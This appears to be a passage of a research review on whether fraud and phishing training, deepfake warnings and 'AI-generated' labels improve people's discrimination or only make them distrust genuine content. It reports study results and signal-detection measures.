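Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, tested a game with 3,000 people in India. One group played the game for about 15 minutes, going through simulated scams and learning the manipulation technique behind each, such as false urgency or an appeal to authority. A second group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and a third played the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser. Everyone then went through clickable mock-ups of five scams and five genuine scenarios.

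Players of ShieldUp! recognised more scams than either of the other groups. Both the players and the people who watched the videos also became more sceptical of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. After 21 days that scepticism had gone, while the players' gain in recognising scams remained. If this result held up, the training would have a lasting benefit and only a temporary drawback. But Roy and colleagues planned the follow-up only for the two trained groups, so it lacks an untrained comparison. Each round also reused the same storylines with cosmetic changes, so people may have become familiar with them.

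More recent training programmes use AI to make simulated scams respond to what trainees type. Undergraduates who took part in the *ImmuniFraug* (2026) simulation reported becoming more vigilant about AI-generated fraud. Their vigilance could reflect better judgement or general distrust.

### Interest in honest investments

Distrusting investments can also cost people money, because someone who avoids all of them loses the returns on the honest ones. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave some of their 1,976 American participants a three-minute video or an equivalent text about five techniques that fraudsters use, including promises of enormous returns and claims that everyone else is buying. The rest got no lesson. All participants then said how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one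 legitimate offer, which was copied word for word from a large brokerage firm.

| Lesson | Interest in fraudulent offers (1–10) | Interest in the legitimate offer (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Without a lesson, people liked the frauds slightly better than the honest investment. Both lessons reversed this, reducing interest in the frauds by more than two points and in the legitimate offer by a third to two-thirds of a point.

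People might show low interest in a product simply because they dislike it, so Burke and colleagues also asked participants to spread 20 balls over five possible outcomes, from losing most of their money to making a lot. People without a lesson put the chance of losing money on the frauds at 29%, while those with a lesson put it at about 55%. For the legitimate offer, the figure rose only from 32% to about 36%.

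The side effect on the first day was small but statistically significant, though the result depended on a single legitimate offer. The summary of the published version, by Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), reports "no evidence" that the lessons reduced willingness to invest generally, but this describes only the results six months later, when interest in legitimate offers no longer differed between the groups.

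A larger trial is under way in the Philippines, where 67% of people report receiving scam offers every month and only 0.3% of households own formal financial assets. According to *Too Good To Be True*, published by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, 5,000 city residents will judge ten advertisements, some legitimate and some fraudulent. They will then see either the regulator's standard checklist, rules of thumb about unrealistic returns, or a prompt to consider whether they would recommend the investment to a friend. About a month later, the researchers will test them with an offer outside the survey and explain the test straight afterwards. Results are due in 2027. Every group receives advice, so the trial should show which kind causes the least distrust more clearly than how much distrust advice causes compared with no advice.

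### Phishing emails and the response criterion

Laboratory studies of phishing often use signal detection theory, usually with phishing as the signal. People do moderately well without training. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew they were looking for phishing correctly judged about three in four phishing emails and about three in four genuine ones. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* compared what people believed about an email with what they would do with it. Participants acted cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at detecting phishing. This was true whether or not the researchers had told them how common phishing was, so knowing the base rate may not make people much more or less cautious.

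Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, measured d′ and c before an online course, straight after it and five months later. The course has twelve chapters and takes nearly two hours, and students must pass an exercise before each new chapter.

| | Before | Straight after | Five months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails recognised | 63% | 90% | 85% |
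| Genuine emails accepted | 80% | 91% | 94% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| c, with "genuine" as the signal | −0.27 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

Berens and colleagues report c, the measure of response bias, with the opposite sign and read their positive values as a tendency to call emails phishing. Their percentages show the reverse, because before the course students accepted many more phishing emails than they rejected genuine ones. After five months the students had therefore drifted back towards trust, not towards overcaution as Berens and colleagues worried.

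Straight after the course, c was 0.25 higher than before, though this could be chance. Students still accepted more genuine emails, because their discrimination between genuine and phishing emails had doubled. This is weak evidence, because the figures come from only 16 of the 46 students who started, there was no control group, and every test used the same screenshots.

People can get better at telling phishing from genuine email, and become no more suspicious overall, even without taking a course. Coventry and Briggs found that an email display highlighting important details about the sender improved detection of phishing without adding unwanted response bias.

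Lessons about persuasion have been less successful. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* compared ways of training people, including conversation with a voice assistant. The groups differed on five of 14 phishing emails but on none of 14 genuine ones, and people in every group were too suspicious of the genuine emails. One participant rejected a real message from a mayor's office because they thought the office was being used as the "authority".

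### Fading and reminders

Most of the benefits fade, and those from short lessons seem to fade fastest. In Robb and Wendel's first experiment, interactive training added 1.1 correct answers out of 12 after about three and a half days, but half as many after eleven and a half. In a later group tested at four weeks, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant. Participants partly chose when to come back, so these intervals are less exact than they look. DeLiema and colleagues also found that the effect on scam detection had weakened after two to three weeks.

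The effects of longer courses last longer. Berens and colleagues adapted their course from one that Reinheimer and colleagues had tested in a German public administration, where the improvement was still significant after four months but not after six. The students in the Berens study still did well at five months, which fits that pattern, although they were younger than the participants in the earlier study and had passed an exercise after every chapter.

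Burke and colleagues ran the best test of reminders. Three months after the trained participants had watched the video or read the text, a random half of them received the other version as a reminder. After six months, people who had seen only one lesson were as interested in fraudulent offers as people who had seen none. Those who had received the reminder rated the fraudulent offers about half a point lower than the control group did, and their interest in legitimate offers did not differ significantly from the control group's. They were also more likely to pass a short test on checking investments, which 43% of the control group passed.

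A reminder can therefore restore some of the benefit without leaving lasting distrust. It is unknown whether it restores the distrust for a few days, because nobody asked participants about legitimate offers straight after the reminder. The remaining benefit was also modest, since at six months every group, including the one that got the reminder, was still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the honest offers. Among people with the lowest cognitive test scores, those who had read only the text were less worried about losing money to fraud than those who had read nothing.

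### Why fraud training sometimes does better

One explanation is that fraudulent messages contain cues that people can check. In Robb and Wendel's test, every genuine email came from the organisation's own domain, and every fake came from somewhere else, such as redcross.biz or a Gmail account. The sender's domain was therefore nearly perfect evidence for anyone who had learned to check it. Headlines have no comparable cue, since emotional or polarising language is also common in honest journalism.

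Several results support this. Trained participants in the second Social Security experiment opened twice as many email headers as the control group. The training helped with emails but not with texts, where people could not use the cues. In a version of Robb and Wendel's email program that listed every sender's domain, even written tips improved people's judgements of emails. In the course that Berens and colleagues tested, students learned to recognise every phishing email whose link led to an unrelated address. They remained poor at spotting slightly misspelt domains, recognising 46% of them before the course and 42% five months later.

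But a visible cue helps only if genuine messages lack it. In the Kenyan experiment, seven of the eight scams contained a feature that the tips warned about, but so did two of the four genuine messages. Scams were therefore less than twice as likely as genuine messages to contain such a feature, which is too small a difference to justify rejecting a message when most messages are genuine. OPM's 2015 breach notice would also have failed Robb and Wendel's domain test, because a contractor sent it from its own address. Organisations that scammers impersonate can partly fix this by keeping links, urgent wording and unfamiliar addresses out of their own messages. Kubilay and colleagues were surprised to find shortened links and capital letters in several official texts from Kenyan banks and the phone company Safaricom.

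*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (Winokur, Treiman and colleagues, 2026) introduces test emails that could show how much the cues matter. Each genuine email is paired with a phishing email about the same workplace matter, and some of the genuine ones contain links, generic greetings or deadlines. Everyone in the study had brief phishing training, so it cannot show what the training changed. The emails would work well in a trial that also included an untrained group.

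A second explanation is that people can check a suspicious message through an official channel. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by AI, already distrusted even professional-looking messages if they asked for something that would normally come through Teams, by phone or through an internal website. In real life, official channels make it much less harmful to reject a genuine message at first, as with the pensioner who rings the bank back. But they cannot explain the better test results, because participants in these experiments had nobody to ring. People also rarely check when they can. In *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, participants chose to seek more information about only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones. ShieldUp! taught players to verify claims through official channels, but they still became more sceptical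 of genuine offers at first.

The remaining explanation is practice with genuine examples. Robb and Wendel trained people on three genuine and three fake messages, and most of the messages on which people improved significantly were genuine ones from the same agency. The lessons in ShieldUp! focused on scams, and players lost some trust in genuine offers. In some of the news games, feedback on real headlines similarly protected trust in genuine news.

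However, interactive training differs from written tips in more than its use of genuine examples. It also gave people practice, feedback and tips placed next to the evidence, any of which might have helped. But the quality of the cues explains more of the differences among the other results than practice does. Burke and colleagues offered no practice, and their lessons caused little distrust. Written tips alone improved recognition of genuine messages in the study by DeLiema and colleagues, had no effect on it in Robb and Wendel's, and made people reject genuine messages in Kenya. To isolate the effect of genuine examples, a researcher would have to give two groups the same interactive lesson, one with only scams and one with a mixture, and then test both on genuine messages from senders neither lesson had covered.

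## Experiments on general warnings about deepfakes

Anti-fraud training worked best when people could check something definite, such as the sender's domain. Videos have no equivalent that viewers can rely on, so someone who has learned only that deepfakes exist has a reason to doubt every clip but no way to tell which are fake.

### A warning above a political speech

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such a warning on American voters in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording, and half saw a deepfake in which software had laid a computer-generated copy of the actor's face over the original. A random half of each group also saw a notice above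 the clip, headed "WARNING", which did not refer to the clip but stated that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

The second experiment used real footage of the Republican Mitt Romney promising, in a 2002 debate, to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise could easily have struck them as fake. For ethical reasons, the experiment included no deepfake of Romney. Participants then said how far they agreed that a computer had faked or manipulated the video.

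| Clip | Agreed it was fake | Neither | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake of the actor, no warning | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Deepfake of the actor, warning | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Real Romney clip, no warning | 24% | 46% | 30% |
| Real Romney clip, warning | 35% | 41% | 25% |

The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on the seven-point scale, of the genuine recording of the actor by 0.73, and of the Romney footage by 0.26. The difference between the increases for the deepfake and the actor's genuine recording could be due to chance. Unwarned viewers could not tell those two clips apart, and the warning did not improve detection.

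The doubt also changed what people believed about Romney's record. The share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points, so wrongly rejecting the video left people with a false belief.

The size of these effects depends on where the warning appeared. A viewer who sees a warning directly above a clip may reasonably take it as a hint about that clip. The same words in a newspaper a week earlier would probably have less effect. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how quickly the effect fades, and that they tested an alarmist message but not every other way of informing people. Their deepfake was also unusually hard to detect, because it put an actor's face on the same actor speaking the same words.

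### When people already expect fakes

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed each of 1,093 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips, and 34.1% noticed something out of the ordinary. In a second group, a well-known deepfake replaced one of the clips, and 32.9% noticed something. The researchers showed a third group the same clips as the second, but told them beforehand that at least one was a deepfake and asked them to pick out the fakes. In this group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake. All the others wrongly picked at least one genuine clip, and 45% of the group picked more than one clip.

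The figure of 21.6% understates how well people did, because a single mistake anywhere in the set counts as failure. Someone who judged each clip separately and was right 74% of the time would get all five right about 22% of the time. Among those who picked only one clip, 39% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Scoring whole sets also doesn't show accuracy on real and fake clips separately, so the share who recognised the deepfake, whether or not they also rejected genuine clips, could be anywhere from 22% to 67%.

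Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have spread suspicion to the genuine clips. Their design cannot show this, because no group received a warning before watching five genuine clips, and the unwarned groups answered a different question. The words "at least one" may also have led people to pick several. A comparison among the unwarned participants is more informative. Those who had already heard of deepfakes were about 12 points more likely to report something odd, after adjustment for age and other characteristics, but they were not significantly better at noticing when a deepfake was present. This is consistent with their applying a stricter standard for what counts as genuine without being better at telling genuine clips from deepfakes, although people who follow news about deepfakes may differ from others in many ways.

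In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) had 210 people judge 16 ten-second clips of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes. One group first read a text about the harm deepfakes can do and answered a question on it. Another could earn a £3 bonus for a correct judgement, and a control group got neither. In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) showed 454 volunteers 10 real and 10 fake clips from the same public collection. About half of the volunteers first read ten tips, such as to look for overly smooth skin or unnatural facial hair.

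Köbis and colleagues report how many answers in each group were correct and how many were "authentic", so readers can work out each group's accuracy on real and fake clips separately. Somoray and Miller report enough to do this only for both groups together.

| Study and group | Real clips accepted | Fakes recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Köbis and colleagues, control | 76% | 38% |
| Köbis and colleagues, awareness text | 74% | 43% |
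| Köbis and colleagues, payment | 76% | 40% |
| Somoray and Miller, both groups | 61% | 60% |

Neither the text nor the money significantly changed accuracy or bias. The group that read about the dangers of deepfakes leaned slightly further towards "fake", by about 0.1 in c, but with only about 70 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real shift of that size. Volunteers who read the tips judged 61% of clips correctly, compared with 60% for those who did not, and neither group leaned towards either answer. However, some volunteers had posted their own tips in the comments under the recruitment advertisements, where people in the control group could have read them.

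Participants in the two studies were about equally skilled, with a d′ of roughly 0.5, but those in the first were far more trusting. Somoray and Miller suspect that their unpaid volunteers, who had been promised a score, tried harder and relied less on the assumption that what they see is real. The criterion differed much more between the two samples than between the groups within either study.

Warnings raised suspicion in the American experiments but not in these two, most likely because Köbis and colleagues and Somoray and Miller told everyone, including the control groups, that half the clips were fake. Participants who had been told this had little further reason for suspicion after reading about the dangers of deepfakes. The voters in the American experiments had no reason to expect a fake until they read the warning. These two null results are therefore weak evidence of how a warning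 affects someone who is just scrolling through videos.

All of these clips came from face-swapping software of around 2020, so the results reflect what people could see in the fakes of that time. Newer generators make some of the advice obsolete.

### Lessons about fake images

A lesson can do more than a warning because it tells people what to look for. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons about AI-generated images. The first was a written list of common errors, such as merged fingers, wrong shadows or unreadable text. The second added a picture of each error, and the third turned the same pictures into a timed game in which people clicked on the error. In the fourth, people practised on five real and five fake images and received feedback but no tips. The fifth explained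 how image generators work.

All participants then judged five real and ten fake images. The main study had 1,112 American participants, and a replication with preregistered hypotheses had 561 others. Each cell below gives the main study's result first and the replication's second. d′ and c treat "real" as the signal and are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images accepted | d′ | c |
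| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61%, 68% | 84%, 83% | 1.28, 1.45 | −0.35, −0.24 |
| List of errors | 69%, 80% | 83%, 78% | 1.44, 1.60 | −0.23, 0.04 |
| List with pictures | 74%, 81% | 80%, 83% | 1.49, 1.84 | −0.09, −0.04 |
| Spot-the-error game | 66%, 78% | 81%, 75% | 1.30, 1.43 | −0.24, 0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 60%, 69% | 84%, 85% | 1.26, 1.54 | −0.38, −0.27 |
| How generators work | 64%, 72% | 84%, 80% | 1.37, 1.43 | −0.31, −0.14 |

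Both lists improved discrimination in both samples, and the pictures helped, but the lists also made people stricter. The game seems only to have made people stricter, since d′ hardly changed in either sample while c rose by 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Players saw the same errors and pictures as readers of the illustrated list, so the material cannot explain the difference. They may have been too busy watching the timer to learn much.

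Geissler and colleagues did not show that any lesson improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images", although they conclude that lessons can do so. They planned to conclude that a lesson did no harm only if the whole confidence interval for its effect on real images lay within five percentage points of zero. In the main study, the lesson explaining how generators work met this standard but did not significantly improve detection. For the illustrated list, the interval ran from a loss of nine points to a gain of one. In the repeat study, the game lowered acceptance of real images by a statistically significant 8.5 points.

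The illustrated list is still the lesson most likely to do more good than harm. If 5% of images are fake, it would lead people to reject about six more fakes in every 1,000 images. It would also lead them to reject 38 more real images by the main study's figures, but only two more by the repeat's. Two weeks later, the benefit was no longer statistically significant in the main study, but in the repeat, readers of the list still recognised more fakes than the control group.

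Some of the fakes came from DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023, and the lessons used its pictures to show the errors. Tips about merged fingers may not help people spot fakes without them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) tested training on fake faces from several old and new generators. Training improved recognition of fakes in nine of ten conditions. But general-purpose training lowered accuracy on real faces for some of the generators, including GPT-5, while training designed for a particular generator did not. Outside an experiment, though, people rarely know which generator might have made an image.

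Professional training can do better. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training improved analysts' ability to tell real images from fake ones, though its review of earlier work notes that such training often makes people more sceptical of real images. In one of those earlier studies, which Geissler and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues attributed this scepticism to lessons that contained no real faces. The practice with feedback included real images, and it was the only one of the five lessons after which people in both samples accepted real images at least as often as the control group did. But it hardly improved recognition of fakes, perhaps because ten images are too few to learn from.

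### Inoculation against political deepfakes

Inoculation combines an advance warning about deception with teaching people how to spot it. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared text messages about the threat and typical features of deepfakes, an interactive game about identifying them, and no inoculation. Both the text and the game made a political deepfake less credible and increased people's intention to look for more information. The game was not clearly more effective than the text.

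*‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (Zhang, 2026), a news summary by the study's lead author, describes the result as better spotting of deepfakes. However, according to the version in The Conway Daily Sun, each participant saw either a deepfake of Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or one of Donald Trump opposing them. There was no authentic clip for comparison, so the result could equally reflect general distrust.

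*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* used a better test, a preregistered experiment in which 297 people watched either an inoculation video or a control video, then judged ten clips as real or fake. Accuracy was 0.63 standard deviations higher in the inoculated group, a large effect by the standards of this field. General suspicion alone could produce such a gain if most of the clips were fake, but not if half were real. The abstract does not report the proportion of real clips or how accurately people judged them, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

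Political loyalties also affect whether people believe genuine videos. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that information about deepfakes and reminders to consider accuracy helped only sometimes, and not by much. Participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure of their own party in a scandal or flattered the other side. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats accepted as real a genuine clip of President Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19. When people can't tell from the video itself whether it is real, they seem to rely on what they expect or want to be true.

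### What people can see in newer fakes

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated clips made for the study with Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. They compared ways of generating video, not warnings. Viewers judged 64% of the real clips to be real. They recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips that animated a still image, 49% of those that extended the frame of a real video, and 43% of those made from a written description.

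For clips made from a description, those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.2, since viewers also called 36% of the real footage AI-generated. For animated stills, d′ is about 1.2. So even within one study, fakes ranged from nearly impossible to fairly easy for ordinary viewers to pick out.

Studies of portraits disagree in a similar way. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants were right 54% of the time and improved little with repeated sessions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people in their twenties had a balanced accuracy close to 90%. Older people were worse at telling real and AI-generated portraits apart, but they were no more biased towards either answer. The AI model Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated portrait in the test but also labelled 23% of the real photographs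 as AI-generated.

Some viewers and models succeeded, so those portraits still contained usable cues, but many people may not know where to find them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching 80 videos and found no difference in gaze between real and generated ones, so viewers apparently do not look at the flaws without help.

Familiarity can make people less likely to doubt genuine footage, as it did with well-known true headlines in the tests of Bad News. In a small laboratory study, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants rejected 28% of genuine clips of unfamiliar people but only 10% of genuine clips of familiar ones. But much important footage, such as a bystander's recording of a crime, shows people the viewer has never seen.

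### Why a warning may change only the criterion

These results suggest a simple mechanism. If a viewer cannot tell genuine clips from fakes, d′ is zero, and any fall in acceptance of fakes comes with an equal fall in acceptance of genuine clips.

Lewis and colleagues give a formula for what a judgement of "fake" is worth:

P(fake | judged fake) = D × π / [D × π + R × (1 − π)]

Someone who cannot tell fake clips from genuine ones dismisses the same share of each, so the proportion of fakes among the clips they dismiss equals the proportion among all the clips they see. If 5% of clips are fake, 95 of every 100 clips that this person dismisses are genuine, however trusting or suspicious the person is. Somoray and Miller's volunteers did only slightly better. At their rates, more than 90 of every 100 dismissed clips would be genuine if 5% of all clips were fake.

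To someone with a d′ of zero, every clip looks equally likely to be fake. At this base rate, extra suspicion is worthwhile for that person only if believing a fake does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine clip. The sensible policy is to accept every clip unless the harm exceeds that threshold, and then to trust none without outside confirmation. A vague increase in doubt is not the best response in either case.

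The voters' reactions to the actor's two clips fit this account well. The results of the lessons on images do not contradict it, because those fakes contained errors that people could learn to see. Under this account, a warning may make people stricter or have no effect, so the null results of Köbis and colleagues and of Somoray and Miller are also compatible with it.

That compatibility is a weakness, because part of the account is true by definition. Nobody can learn to see cues that don't exist. The account could be wrong in claiming that ordinary viewers have no usable cues left in current fakes, and that a warning does not lead them to cues they had been overlooking. The portrait studies are already evidence against the first claim for some kinds of image.

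A trial could test the second half of the account. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a general warning or an unrelated notice, then show them real clips and matched clips generated by current models. Neither group should be told what share of the clips is fake. If d′ were near zero without the warning and clearly higher with it, the account would be wrong for those clips. If only c rose, the account would still hold. A third group could be allowed to search for the source of each clip. If that group did better, the account would still hold, because the useful cue would lie outside the video, but the result would be a good reason to word warnings as advice on how to check.

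The trial could use the 21 pairs of human-made and AI-generated videos described in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). The pairs are matched by topic and scene, and the generated videos come from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The trial would not need to be large. If scores varied as much as they did in the study by Köbis and colleagues, a little over 100 people per group, each rating about 20 real and 20 fake clips, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 in d′.

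## Experiments on labels attached to single items

Unlike a general warning, a correct label on an item can help even someone who can't tell a deepfake from a genuine clip. Clayton and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Real solutions for fake news?* (2020). General warnings made participants disbelieve some true headlines. A "rated false" tag reduced belief in the false stories more than a general warning did.

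Labels can still cause distrust. People may doubt a true item because it is labelled, or take the labels as a sign that fakes are everywhere and grow suspicious of news in general. They may also come to trust unlabelled items too much.

### True headlines labelled "AI-generated"

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) is the fullest test of AI labels on news and reports two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Eight were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and eight were false and came from fact-checking websites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one written by ChatGPT from the full article, and each participant saw the original for half the stories and the ChatGPT version for the other half. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1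 to 6, and the others rated how likely they would be to share them.

Altay and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to five groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline, and the third saw it on half of them. The fourth saw it on half the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half the human-written ones. The fifth saw no AI labels, but every false headline carried a label saying it was false.

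| Headline and label | Compared with | Change in rating (accuracy and sharing combined) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written, labelled as AI | AI-written headlines in the group without labels | −0.17 |
| Human-written, wrongly labelled as AI | Unlabelled human-written headlines in the same group | −0.12 |
| Human-written, wrongly labelled as AI | Human-written headlines in the group without labels | −0.18 |
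| False, labelled as false | False headlines in the group without labels | −0.56 |

Ratings of accuracy alone fell by 0.21 points for correctly labelled AI headlines and by about 0.13 for mislabelled human ones. The fall was about the same for true and false headlines, though among mislabelled human headlines it tended to be slightly larger for true ones. Without labels, participants had rated the AI versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so they did not dislike the writing itself.

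An AI label that lowers belief in true and false headlines equally does not help people tell them apart. The "false" label had more than three times the effect (9.33 percentage points of the scale against 2.66) and appeared only on false headlines, so it lowered belief only in those. The harm from the AI label was small, though. Participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones, and the label lowered a true headline's rating by about a sixth of that difference.

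Some of this doubt could be reasonable outside the experiment. Suppose that 5% of headlines are false, and that AI writes 40% of the false ones but only 10% of the true ones. A headline with a correct AI label then has a 17% chance of being false, compared with about 3% for one without. In the experiment, AI had written half the true headlines and half the false ones, so the label gave no indication of whether a headline was true, but participants could not have known this.

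The result agrees with earlier work. Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about COVID-19 and attributed them to either a human or an AI reporter. When each participant saw only one kind of attribution, the AI tag lowered accuracy ratings by 0.07 points for true headlines and 0.09 for false ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. When participants saw both kinds mixed together, it lowered both ratings by 0.14 points. This mixed format is closer to a news feed, where labelled and unlabelled items appear side by side.

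Longoni and colleagues describe the average falls as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, but these figures are hundredths of a point on the four-point scale, so the falls are much smaller than they look. Altay and Gilardi convert the figures to 1.9 and 3.6 percentage points, close to their own results.

### What readers think the label means

"Generated by AI" could describe an article that a program researched and wrote alone, or one that a journalist wrote and a program polished. Altay and Gilardi tested which of these readers have in mind. In their second experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten headlines each for both accuracy and sharing. One group saw no labels and another saw labels without an explanation. Three more groups saw the same labels after reading a definition:

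| Definition of "AI-generated" | Effect of the label compared with no label |
| --- | --- |
| None given | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | not significant |
| AI improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article | not significant |

People who got no definition of the label reacted like people who had read that AI did everything. When asked what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article (5.11 out of 7) and least strongly that AI had chosen the topic (3.29). So the distrust probably comes from the idea that a machine wrote the text unsupervised, although the experiment did not vary the writing and the choice of topic separately.

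Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports on tests in which readers saw different versions of real disclosures. Trust fell when readers learned that a newsroom had used AI. Explaining why and how the newsroom used it, and what checks people made, did little to reassure them.

One likely reason for the difference is that readers of a news site can skip the explanation and notice only the letters "AI", whereas Altay and Gilardi asked participants a question about the definition before showing any headlines, and then repeated the definition. The outcomes also differ, because someone can believe a headline and still trust the newsroom less for using AI.

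### Believing the article but trusting the outlet less

Toff and Simon found that combination in *Or they could just not use it?*. They had 1,483 Americans read one of three articles written by a commercial AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the investigation of Hunter Biden. The byline named an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". A random half of the articles carried a notice that the outlet had used AI to generate them, and a random half ended with links to the reports the AI had drawn on.

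The notice lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but did not significantly change how accurate or fair people found the article. These null results matter as much as the fall in trust, because the question is whether labels make people reject genuine information, and these readers did not reject it. Trusting the publisher less is a different judgement, and not obviously a mistaken one, since an outlet that lets a program write its news may well be less careful than one that does not.

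The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news most and those who knew most about how journalists work. People who distrusted the news rated the outlet about the same with or without the notice. Yet more than 80% of participants, whether or not they had seen the notice, wanted news organisations to tell readers when they use AI. Toff and Simon call this a dilemma of disclosure, because readers want to be told about AI use but trust an outlet less when it tells them.

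The list of sources largely removed the loss of trust in the outlet that the AI notice caused. This resembles the anti-fraud training results, where people did better when they had something definite to check. However, the experiment does not show that readers followed the links, and the list may have reassured them just by being there.

Sometimes a label has no effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans saw messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some messages were labelled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. The messages shifted people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels. A reader can judge an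 argument for paying athletes without trusting its writer, but a headline reporting an event gives the reader much less to judge, which may be why its source matters more.

### Labels on images

An AI label can be more informative on an image than on a headline. People often take a photograph of an event as evidence that it took place, but an AI-generated picture provides no such evidence. The label is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim that depends on the picture.

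The largest experiments on labelled images measured only how much labels reduce belief in misleading posts. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance, whereas for headlines "false" had more than three times the effect of "AI-generated". That fits the idea that people see AI involvement as more damaging to the credibility of a picture than to that of a sentence.

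In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label again had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a misleading picture would therefore do better to label it as misleading.

Because every image was misleading, Wittenberg and colleagues could not find out whether the same labels make people reject true claims. One way to test this would be to illustrate an accurate article with an AI picture, and a Warwick working paper, *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), comes close to doing so. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues had 2,870 British adults read one real article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. A random half saw the original agency photograph, and the rest saw an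 AI image that closely copied it. Each picture appeared with or without a line stating its origin. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter.

| Picture | Wanted the newsletter | Said the picture was AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
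| AI image with AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor its label significantly changed demand for the newsletter. The study was large enough to rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, so this is reasonable evidence that one labelled picture does not drive many readers away from an established outlet. Ratings of the outlet's quality also barely differed, except that people who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet lower than those who saw the credited photograph.

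The last column suggests a less reassuring explanation: many participants did not take in the label, and a label that few people notice will have little effect, good or bad. Without any text under the picture, participants could not tell the real photograph from the copy. With the correct answer printed there, d′ rose only to about 0.2, even though people spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues also said they had not spotted the label at first.

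Adena and colleagues asked about the picture only after the newsletter decision, and participants had to answer yes or no. People who had never thought about the picture's origin would have had to guess, so the 47.2% does not mean that nearly half the readers had doubted a genuine photograph as they read.

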